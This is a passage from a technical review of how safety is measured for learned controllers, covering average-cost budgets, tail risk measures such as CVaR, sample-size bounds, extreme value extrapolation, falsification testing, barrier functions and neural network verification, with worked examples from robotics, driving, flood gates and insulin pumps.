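CRAX applies the same budget to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each violating step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows violations on 12.5% of steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest. In a task of 1,000 steps, a controller could also stay within the limit in 49 of 50 episodes and violate it on every step of the fiftieth. Its average cost would be 20, which is under the budget, so it would count as safe.

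Training often brings a method's average cost close to the limit, because riskier behaviour tends to earn more reward. On the easiest version of a task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards, five of the seven safe methods ended with an average cost between 24.8 and 25.2. Three of these five count as safe and two as unsafe, but the differences between them are much smaller than the uncertainty in scores on this task, which is about 5% with ten training runs.

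Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget suits battery use or wear, for example, but makes no sense for collisions. They gave every method a budget of zero on Safety-Gymnasium and reported the share of episodes without any violation. On the hardest version of the driving task, their own method had an average cost of 18, below the customary budget of 25, but broke a limit in 32% of episodes. None of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

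Their results include a real counterpart to X and Y. In a swimming task with a speed limit, their method had an average cost of 0.87 and violated the limit in about 2% of episodes. A competing method, CUP, had an average cost of 0.14 but violated the limit in about 10%. The cost of a violating episode therefore averaged roughly 40 units with the first method and between 1 and 2 with CUP. Both average costs varied a great deal, so their order could change with more training runs.

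The evidence is mixed on how much reward is lost under a stricter budget. When Wagner and colleagues raised the competing methods' budget from 0 to 15, those methods became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward, which suggests that a stricter budget reduces reward only slightly on those tasks. In CRAX, however, cutting PPOLag's budget from 25 to 15 lowered its reward by much more than raising the budget to 35 increased it.

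### Controllers that do nothing

A controller can stay within a safety limit by failing to do its task. In one CRAX task, a six-legged robot should walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. At the hardest level, only two feet may touch the floor. Four of the seven safe methods earned a reward of 0.0 at this level, and a fifth earned 0.1. All five count as safe because their costs were between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the budget. A controller trained without constraints earned a reward of 15.6, at a cost of 136.

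A robot that falls over can look safe for the same reason. A fall ends the episode, so no more cost builds up, and this task has no separate penalty for falling. Similarly, in the humanoid speed-limit task, the FOCOPS method stayed within the budget throughout training but barely learned to run. Its final reward was 228, against 2,443 for PPOLag.

Wagner and colleagues deal with this by reporting a "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. A controller that does nothing useful scores about zero, and so does one that always breaks the limit. But a controller that earns 100 per episode and breaks the limit in half of them scores the same as one that earns 50 and never breaks it. To distinguish such controllers, they also report the share of episodes without violations.

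### Merging reward and violations

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of industrial planning tasks such as running power grids and scheduling chemical plants, argue against judging methods by any single merged score. They first look for methods that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other method has both a higher reward and fewer violations. They then compare these methods with

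$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are the reward and the violations, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. Suppose one method has a reward of 1.0 and violations of 0.5, and another has 0.6 and 0.1. At $\alpha=0.5$ both score 0.25, and a reader who saw only that number would think them interchangeable. As with controllers A and C earlier, the ranking depends on the weight: the first method wins when $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and the second when it is below. Ramanujam and colleagues calculate the score for 101 values of $\alpha$ and plot the results, so readers can see where the ranking changes.

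Their final step is less convincing. They choose the method that wins over the widest range of $\alpha$ as the best, which treats every weight as equally reasonable. For a system that can kill people, weights close to 1 are not reasonable. Rescaling also hides large differences. If three methods have violations of 0, 100 and 10,000, the rescaled figures are 0, 0.01 and 1, and the second method looks almost perfect. The authors acknowledge that this sometimes favours methods with high rewards. Pareto efficiency does not guarantee safety either. The method that was most often efficient, in seven of eight environments, stayed within the cost budget in only five.

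### A sluice on the Danish coast

Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark connects to the North Sea through 14 gates, which human operators open and close. The fjord's water level should stay between 0 and 25 cm above a national reference height, because high water floods houses and low water dries out nesting sites. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for the gates by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the fjord. For comparison, they also turned the Danish Coastal Authority's operating guidelines into a fixed set of rules, working with the authority. They simulated both kinds of controller over three periods of three days, using sea levels and winds recorded in 2018.

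| Sea level | Controller | Time in safe range | Greatest depth of violation | Gate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rules | 63.2% | 1 mm | 26 |
| Normal | Learned | 100% | none | 40 |
| Low | Rules | 82.0% | 2 mm | 36 |
| Low | Learned | 100% | none | 37 |
| High | Rules | 76.9% | 20 mm | 26 |
| High | Learned | 100% | none | 32 |

The rules left the fjord outside its limits for longest under normal conditions, at more than 26 hours out of 72, but the level was never more than a millimetre too low. This is probably because the rules drain the fjord until it reaches 0 cm, the lower edge of the safe range. The largest violation, 2 cm, came with high seas, when the fjord was out of range for about 17 hours. Anyone worried about flooded houses would pay more attention to the high-seas case, although its violation rate was lower.

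The learned controllers moved the gates more often, about 50% more under normal conditions, which adds wear. Boats waited at most about nine minutes under either controller, and fish could pass for a similar share of the time. Training used a weighted sum of time out of range, waiting boats, gate movements and blocked fish, but Kristjansen and colleagues reported each result separately, so readers can see the extra wear. They call the choice of weights a political matter.

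The perfect safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Each learned controller was tested on the same three days it was trained on, had a sea-level forecast accurate to within 5 mm, and was the best of three attempts. The rules used no forecast. The simulation also treats the fjord's surface as flat, but strong wind can make readings at different places differ by 70 cm. Compared with an error of that size, a 1 mm violation means little, and so does the learned controllers' smallest safety margin, 3.5 cm. In another experiment with 50 controllers for each setting, the worst was out of range about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days, and only by millimetres.

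### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little lets blood sugar rise, which does most of its damage over years. Doctors therefore set one target for general control and separate limits for the more immediate danger.

The usual targets for adults come from an international consensus panel that met in 2019. Glucose should be between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the time, or nearly 17 hours a day. It should be below 70 for less than 4% of the time (58 minutes a day) and below 54 for less than 1% (14 minutes). Using two low thresholds takes into account how far glucose falls as well as how often. Suppose two patients both spend 76% of the time in range, but one is too low for 2% of the time and the other for 8%. The second is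 in much more danger, which time in range alone would not show. For older and frail patients, the panel relaxed the first target to 50% and tightened the limit on time below 70 to 1%.

These targets don't account for how long each violation lasts. Over two weeks, 4% of the time is about 13 hours, which could mean an hour on most nights or two whole nights.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for the controllers in these pumps requires manufacturers to supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, and to study how people use the device, but it sets no minimum for time in range. The FDA does set numerical accuracy requirements for the integrated glucose sensors that feed such controllers. Manufacturers must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings are within 20% of the true blood glucose value. No reading may be above 180 mg/dL when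 the true value is below 70 mg/dL, because a pump that acted on such a reading could give more insulin to someone whose blood sugar was already dangerously low.

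## Measuring the worst fraction of outcomes

The average cost doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes, as with controllers X and Y in the previous section. Value at risk (VaR) and CVaR describe the episodes with the highest costs.

Both start from a tail fraction $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for the worst tenth of episodes. VaR is the lowest cost that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed:

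$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z : P(C>z)\le\alpha\}$$

Capping VaR is therefore the same as imposing a chance constraint. CVaR is the average cost within the worst fraction, which equals the average of VaR over all smaller tail fractions:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(C)\,du$$

To estimate CVaR from a test of $n$ episodes, sort the costs from lowest, $C_{(1)}$, to highest, $C_{(n)}$, and average the top $\alpha n$ of them:

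$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=n-\alpha n+1}^{n} C_{(i)}$$

With 100 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the average of the ten most costly. (Some authors label the same quantity by the fraction they leave out, so their "CVaR at 0.9" is also the average of the worst tenth.)

The table compares three records of 100 episodes, all with a mean cost well within the customary budget of 25.

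| Measure | 100 episodes cost 10 | 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 99 cost 0, 1 costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| VaR, worst tenth | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst hundredth | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Episodes over budget | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Maximum | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The middle record is an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). The mean does not show that one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. VaR is even more misleading, because it is only the value at which the worst tenth begins, which here is just above zero. CVaR shows the problem, but it is an average, so it cannot distinguish ten episodes at 100 from one at 1,000. The maximum can, but it depends on a single episode and tends to rise as a test runs longer.

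When costs cannot be negative, the CVaR of the worst tenth is at most ten times the mean. It equals ten times the mean when all the cost falls in the worst tenth, as in the last two records. A true mean of 2.5 or less would therefore guarantee a CVaR within a budget of 25.

### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Alternatives to CVaR include the mean plus a penalty for variance. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose six axioms for choosing among risk measures. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and they define the risk as the size of that deposit.

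- Monotonicity: if one controller costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 5 raises the deposit by 5.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
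- Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

Mean plus variance, a popular risk measure in robotics, violates monotonicity. Suppose four kinds of disturbance are equally likely, and one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under them while another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, yet it is rated riskier, at 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs vary more. Majumdar and Pavone list this measure as satisfying only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

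VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of two systems together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. If each of two robots has an independent 8% chance of costing 100, the worst-tenth VaR of each is zero. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 15%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. VaR also ignores how large the costs in the tail are. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, choosing by VaR favors a controller with a 20% chance of costing ten billion over one that never costs more than 3, because its cost is 0.01 lower at the percentile used there. They note that international bank regulators replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

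CVaR satisfies all six axioms. Raising, shifting or scaling the costs does the same to every VaR in the average, and therefore to CVaR, which depends only on the probabilities of the costs. CVaR is subadditive because, over the worst tenth of outcomes for two robots combined, neither robot's average cost can exceed its average over its own worst tenth. If the two robots' costs rise and fall together, the worst tenths coincide, and the pair's CVaR equals the sum of the individual CVaRs. For the two robots above, CVaR is 80 each and about 106 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

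The plain mean and the worst case also satisfy the axioms, and a theorem shows that every measure that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. The axioms therefore rule out some bad measures but don't determine how much weight to give the tail. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether the two axioms about combining costs suit low-level tasks, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright while it looks at a target, because the robot cannot do the two parts separately.

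CVaR can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a robot's first step leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In the first, the final loss is equally likely to be 35, 13 or 11, and in the second it is equally likely to be 45, 3 or 3. In both situations, the worst two-thirds of outcomes average 24, which is within a limit of 25. Before the first step, the worst two-thirds are 45, 35, 13 and 11, which average 26. So the robot would reject the plan at the start, even though it would accept it after the first step in either situation. Applying CVaR at each step removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

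### Five algorithms and their worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst outcomes of five standard safe-learning algorithms, which all aim to keep the average cost within a budget. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards, and ran each trained controller for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They call a controller tail-safe if its "tail cost", the CVaR over the worst tenth of its episodes, is at most 25.

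| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget | Reward | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
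| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of the nine results was tail-safe, and only CPO's was safe on average. Its worst ten episodes accounted for nearly three-quarters of its total cost, while the other 90 averaged about 6. The remaining eight results were over budget on average, so mean cost alone would have been enough to reject them. Even without its worst tenth of episodes, TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 would average about 40. CPO also earned little reward, so this test has no example of a controller that did its task well and met the average budget but had a dangerous tail.

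Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail cost with four kinds of stricter training, in 38 runs on two of the tasks. In the first, the controller pursued reward only in states from which it predicted it could avoid a violation. The second gave the controller its remaining budget as an input. The third adjusted the penalty based on the costs of the last ten episodes, and the fourth predicted the whole range of future costs for each action. All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose.

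The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted worst quarter of future costs. It was tail-safe in every run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, where the other run had a tail cost of 28.3. On the HalfCheetah task, its reward was 2,868 with a tail cost of zero, while SAC-Lagrangian's was 3,255 with a tail cost of 597. Training on the tail was not always necessary, since a version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean predicted cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where they tried it. Some standard algorithms were also tail-safe when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though only in single runs.

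On four navigation tasks, by contrast, neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming compared it with were ever tail-safe. They argue that a controller can control its tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. On HalfCheetah, where the robot can obey the speed limit by running a little slower, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, with a median reward of 2,931. In the navigation tasks, the robot has to go near hazards to reach its goal. OQ-SAC's safe episodes on PointGoal2 earned almost nothing, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and well rewarded.

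This explanation fits the results, but the type of task could also explain them, because at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task. To test the explanation, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. The tail cost rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen, but no setting was safe, and each result came from a single training run. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within budget, but the tail cost was still 116. Most of the main results come from three training runs, and each run's tail cost is an average over only ten episodes.

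### How many episodes a tail figure needs

Another 100 episodes could easily have produced a different worst ten. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives upper bounds that account for this sampling variation and hold with a stated confidence, whatever the shape of the cost distribution.

The bound on VaR is one of the observed costs. With 29 episodes, the highest cost is a 95% upper bound on the worst-tenth VaR. If the true VaR were higher than all 29 costs, every episode would have fallen outside the worst tenth, which has a probability of at most $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. With 100 episodes, the fifth-highest cost is also a 95% upper bound.

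A bound on CVaR also requires a known maximum cost. Otherwise a cost of any size could hide in a sliver of probability that the test missed, and it could raise the true CVaR without limit. The bound assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of all episodes had the maximum cost, and fills the rest of the worst tenth with the highest costs observed. The share depends on the number of episodes $n$ and the permitted error rate $\delta$:

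$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 100 episodes give $\varepsilon=0.12$, which is larger than the worst tenth itself, so the bound is the maximum cost. Getting a lower bound takes at least 150 episodes, so no single run in Tetteh and Fleming's test could support a useful bound of this kind. Suppose the maximum cost is 1,000 and the worst tenth of episodes cost 100 each, so the observed CVaR is 100. The bound is about 448 after 1,000 episodes and 135 after 100,000.

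To show with this formula that CVaR is at most 25, a tester would need about 240,000 episodes, all with zero cost. The number is this large because the formula is so general. When every episode has zero cost, about 1,200 episodes are enough to show the same limit if the tester instead bounds the probability that an episode has any cost.

These guarantees assume independent episodes and a simulator that matches reality. Vincent and colleagues also show how to allow for a mismatch. If the simulator overstates the share of episodes below any given cost by at most 5 percentage points, the tester can bound the worst twentieth in simulation to make a claim about the worst tenth in reality. For CVaR, the mismatch adds 0.05 to $\varepsilon$. With a maximum cost of 1,000, the bound then cannot fall below 500, however many episodes the tester simulates.

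Choosing the best of several controllers weakens the guarantee too. If a developer tests 20 equally good controllers and deploys the one with the lowest 95% confidence bound, that bound may hold with a probability of only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. To restore 95% confidence in the chosen controller's bound, each bound needs about 99.7% confidence. For VaR, this raises the minimum number of episodes per controller from 29 to 57.

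### Extrapolating beyond the data

In a test of 100 episodes, the worst thousandth amounts to a tenth of an episode, so there is nothing to average. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate such remote tails from outcomes that are bad but not rare. The analyst chooses a high threshold $u$, records by how much each outcome exceeds it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses:

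$$P(C>u+y)\approx P(C>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how fast the tail thins out. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail. At zero the tail shrinks exponentially, and a negative $\xi$ gives it a definite end. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the fitted curve to estimate CVaR beyond the threshold:

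$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{P(C>u)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 5% of episodes have a cost above 100, and the amounts by which they exceed 100 follow a generalized Pareto distribution with $\sigma=40$ and $\xi=0.2$. The worst 0.01% of episodes then have an average cost of about 766. Without the fitted distribution, an evaluator with 10,000 test episodes would have to estimate that average from the single worst one.

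Traffic engineers use the same method to estimate collision rates from near-collisions. They can measure how close a car came to colliding with the brake threat number, which is the braking the car needs to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking it can manage. If this number exceeds 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to field data from Volvo cars to estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals.

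In an invented example, a car exceeds a brake threat number of 0.5 on 100 occasions in 100,000 km, and the fit gives $\sigma=0.1$ and $\xi=-0.1$. The fitted probability that one of these events reaches 1 is then $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000, which means one collision per million kilometres. But an estimate of $\xi$ from 100 near-collisions can easily be off by 0.1. With the same $\sigma$ and a $\xi$ of zero, the model would predict one collision per 150,000 km. With $\xi=-0.2$, the tail would end exactly at 1, and the model would predict no collisions at all.

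The method relies on a theorem that the excesses approach this type of curve as the threshold rises. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) state in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that essentially all common distributions meet the theorem's main condition. But nobody knows how high the threshold must be in a given case. If it is too low, the fit includes ordinary outcomes that follow a different pattern, which biases the estimate. Raising it leaves fewer outcomes to fit. Statistical tests can reject a bad fit, but as Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out, passing one does not prove that the true tail has this form. CVaR is infinite if $\xi$ is 1 or more.

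The fitted tail also omits dangerous states that have not yet led to a conflict, as *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) notes. The driverless taxi that ignored the back half of an articulated bus might have driven for months without a near miss of that kind, and its ordinary braking record would not have predicted the crash. Measurement errors can instead inflate the estimated crash risk. *Shape without scale* (2026) finds that noise in measured positions makes near-collisions look closer than they were.

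Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested the method in a field test covering 250,000 km and found that the extrapolated rate of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics. A new automated system has no such statistics to check against. The estimate also depends considerably on the closeness measure. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, got the best results from a measure based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, call the approach very promising, but found no agreed criteria for choosing the measure. They concluded that none of the alternatives they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

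### Who chooses the tail fraction

Bank regulators chose the risk measure for their industry, but researchers who publish results on learned controllers have mostly chosen their own. Tetteh and Fleming used the worst tenth of outcomes, while an earlier study they cite used the worst half and the worst quarter. The fraction chosen can decide whether a controller passes. For the record with ten episodes at 100, CVaR is 20 for the worst half, 40 for the worst quarter and 100 for the worst tenth, so the controller meets a budget of 25 only when the worst half is used.

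A developer who picks the fraction after seeing the results can pick one at which the system passes. It is safer if a regulator, or whoever else is responsible for the risk, fixes the fraction in advance, or if the developer publishes CVaR at several fractions. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from how people judge risk in each application. That would show people's attitudes to risk, but a regulator might have good reason to be stricter.

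The fraction should also depend on how heavily the system is used. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day has 1,000 trips a day in its worst tenth, and an event that happens once in a million trips occurs about every 100 days. If that event has a weight of 10,000, like a crash in the earlier comparison of controllers A and B, it adds only 0.1 to the CVaR of the worst tenth. Its weight would have to be 2.5 million to use up a budget of 25 by itself. A test of 100 episodes has a one-in-10,000 chance of including the event, so the danger would almost certainly not affect the published figure.

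## Searching for worst cases and proving bounds on them

Testers can use search programs to steer a simulation towards rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Mathematical proofs can sometimes rule failure out under stated conditions. A search succeeds once it finds a single failure, whereas a proof has to cover every case within its conditions, usually infinitely many.

### Turning a requirement into a margin

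A search goes faster if each run shows how close the system came to failing, which a pass-or-fail result does not. Engineers therefore write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and use it to compute a safety margin for each run. The margin is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it violated the requirement.

For the condition that a gap $g$ is at least 5 m, the margin at any moment is $g-5$. The word "always" takes the lowest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. Similarly, "and" takes the lower of two margins and "or" takes the higher. The requirement that the gap always stays at 5 m or more therefore has the margin

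$$\rho_{\text{always}}=\min_t\,(g_t-5)$$

Another requirement might let the gap dip below 8 m as long as it is back at 8 m or more within two seconds:

$$\rho_{\text{recover}}=\min_t\ \max_{t\le s\le t+2}\,(g_s-8)$$

Here are both calculations for a short recording.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Gap − 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
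| Gap − 8 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Highest "gap − 8" from now to 2 s later | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | – | – |

At three seconds, the car breaks the 5 m limit by 1 m. It also breaks the recovery requirement by 1 m, because the gap is 6 m at two seconds and still only 7 m two seconds later. If the requirement allowed three seconds for recovery, the car would meet it by 1 m.

When a requirement combines conditions measured in different units, the choice of units can change which condition sets the overall margin. Suppose a car must meet both a gap limit and a speed limit, and it meets them by 2 m and 1 m/s. The overall margin is the smaller number, 1, which comes from the speed limit. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, its margin becomes 3.6, and the overall margin is 2, from the gap limit. Engineers therefore rescale the conditions before combining them.

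### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification is the search for a run with a negative margin. The tester decides which conditions can vary, such as the starting gap and how hard the car in front brakes, and sets limits on each. An optimisation program picks values, a simulator runs the controller with them, and the program uses the resulting margin to pick the next values. The search stops when the margin turns negative or the time runs out.

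Suppose the cruise controller from the first section is following a car at 30 m/s with its preferred gap of 54 m, and the gap must not fall below 5 m. A search program varies only how much speed the car in front loses instantly, as it might in a collision, and measures the margin by which the smallest gap exceeds 5 m. A loss of 5 m/s leaves a margin of about 37 m, and a loss of 10 m/s leaves about 25 m. The margin is falling by about 2.4 m for each extra metre per second, so the program tries 21 m/s and gets a margin of −1.9 m. A wider search would find that even a gentle stop breaks the limit, a fault that tests at motorway speeds would not reveal. The controller's preferred gap is the distance it travels in 1.8 seconds, which is less than 5 m at any speed below 2.8 m/s.

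Most searches are harder because many things vary at once and the margin does not change smoothly. For example, a small change in an aircraft's position can switch an avoidance manoeuvre from left to right, which makes the margin jump.

A failure that needs an absurd run of bad luck is also less useful to a designer than a plausible one. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure. At every time step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace. It then scores the whole run:

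$$\text{score}=\sum_t \log p(x_t)+\begin{cases}\text{a large bonus} & \text{if the system fails}\\ -\,k\times\text{miss distance} & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$, and $k$ sets how heavily a run is penalised for ending far from a failure. The penalty steers early runs towards near misses. Once the algorithm has found failures, the sum of logarithms favours the likelier ones. Over thousands of runs, reinforcement learning or a tree search shifts the choice of disturbances towards those that score higher.

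Suppose sensor errors follow a bell curve. One path to a crash needs a single error of five standard deviations, and another needs five errors of two standard deviations each. The logarithm of a bell curve drops by half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations, so the single large error lowers it by 12.5 and the five smaller ones lower it by a total of 10. The path with five smaller errors is therefore about 12 times as likely, so the algorithm will rank it higher. This ranking depends on the assumed distribution of errors, and estimating the overall probability of failure requires additional methods.

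If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have missed one. Suppose a crash occurs only when three quantities each fall within a window covering 1% of their range, and the safety margin measured outside those windows does not help locate them. Each random run then has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the crash, and guiding the search does not improve that chance. A guided search that finds nothing also does not support a statistical claim, because its runs are not random draws from the conditions of use.

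### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Proofs handle infinitely many cases by working with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states under any allowed disturbance. If none of those states breaks a limit, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers.

Suppose a car is between 44 and 46 m behind another and closing at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s. After one second the gap is between 41.5 and 44.5 m, and after ten seconds it is between 19 and 31 m. This proves that the gap stays above 5 m for ten seconds. The same calculation cannot prove this for 16 seconds, because by then the lower bound has fallen to 4 m.

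Exact sets are hard to compute for complicated systems, so most tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This keeps the proof valid but can cause false alarms. For example, if a tool stores separate ranges for gap and speed, its set includes a fast car with a small gap, even if the controller always slows down when the gap is small.

A barrier function avoids following the system through time. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The designer has to show that, from every state in the set, some available action satisfies

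$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As $h$ gets closer to zero, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, so a system that starts in the set and always satisfies the condition never leaves.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let $d$ be the distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the hardest braking available. The stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, so the spare distance is a suitable barrier:

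$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Full braking keeps $h$ constant, which means a permitted action always exists. For any acceleration $a$, the condition works out as

$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

With $b=6$ m/s² and $\alpha=1$ per second, a car travelling at 24 m/s needs 48 m to stop. At 72 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 24 m and the car may hold its speed. At 60 m, $h$ is 12 m and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. At 48 m, $h$ is zero and the car must brake at the full 6 m/s².

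This proof depends on the value of $b$. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car needs 72 m to stop, so if it starts braking 60 m from the obstacle it will hit it, although the calculation showed 12 m to spare. A designer could assume 2 m/s² to allow for ice, but then the car must start slowing more than 144 m from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

### What tools can prove about neural networks

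Engineers can find a barrier by hand for a car on a line, but a learned controller may contain thousands of neurons. In the networks that verification tools handle best, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tool takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. It returns either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or an input that violates it, unless it runs out of time.

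Suppose a tiny network computes $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1 by itself, so adding their upper bounds gives 2, which is too loose. Splitting the inputs at zero proves the bound, because in each half one term is zero and the other is at most 1. The best current tools also pass bounds through the network and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron.

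The standard test for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to carry on or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stores its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), 45 neural networks that together approximate an early version of the table take up about 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

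Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network must advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 in this year's edition of the annual contest for verification tools, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The properties hold in 139 checks and fail in 47.

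Other proofs cover smaller regions of input. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these the network never gives any wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives particular kinds of wrong advice.

The contest also shows how far the tools reach beyond ACAS Xu.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Settled by the best tool |
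|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| Learned safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Photograph classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

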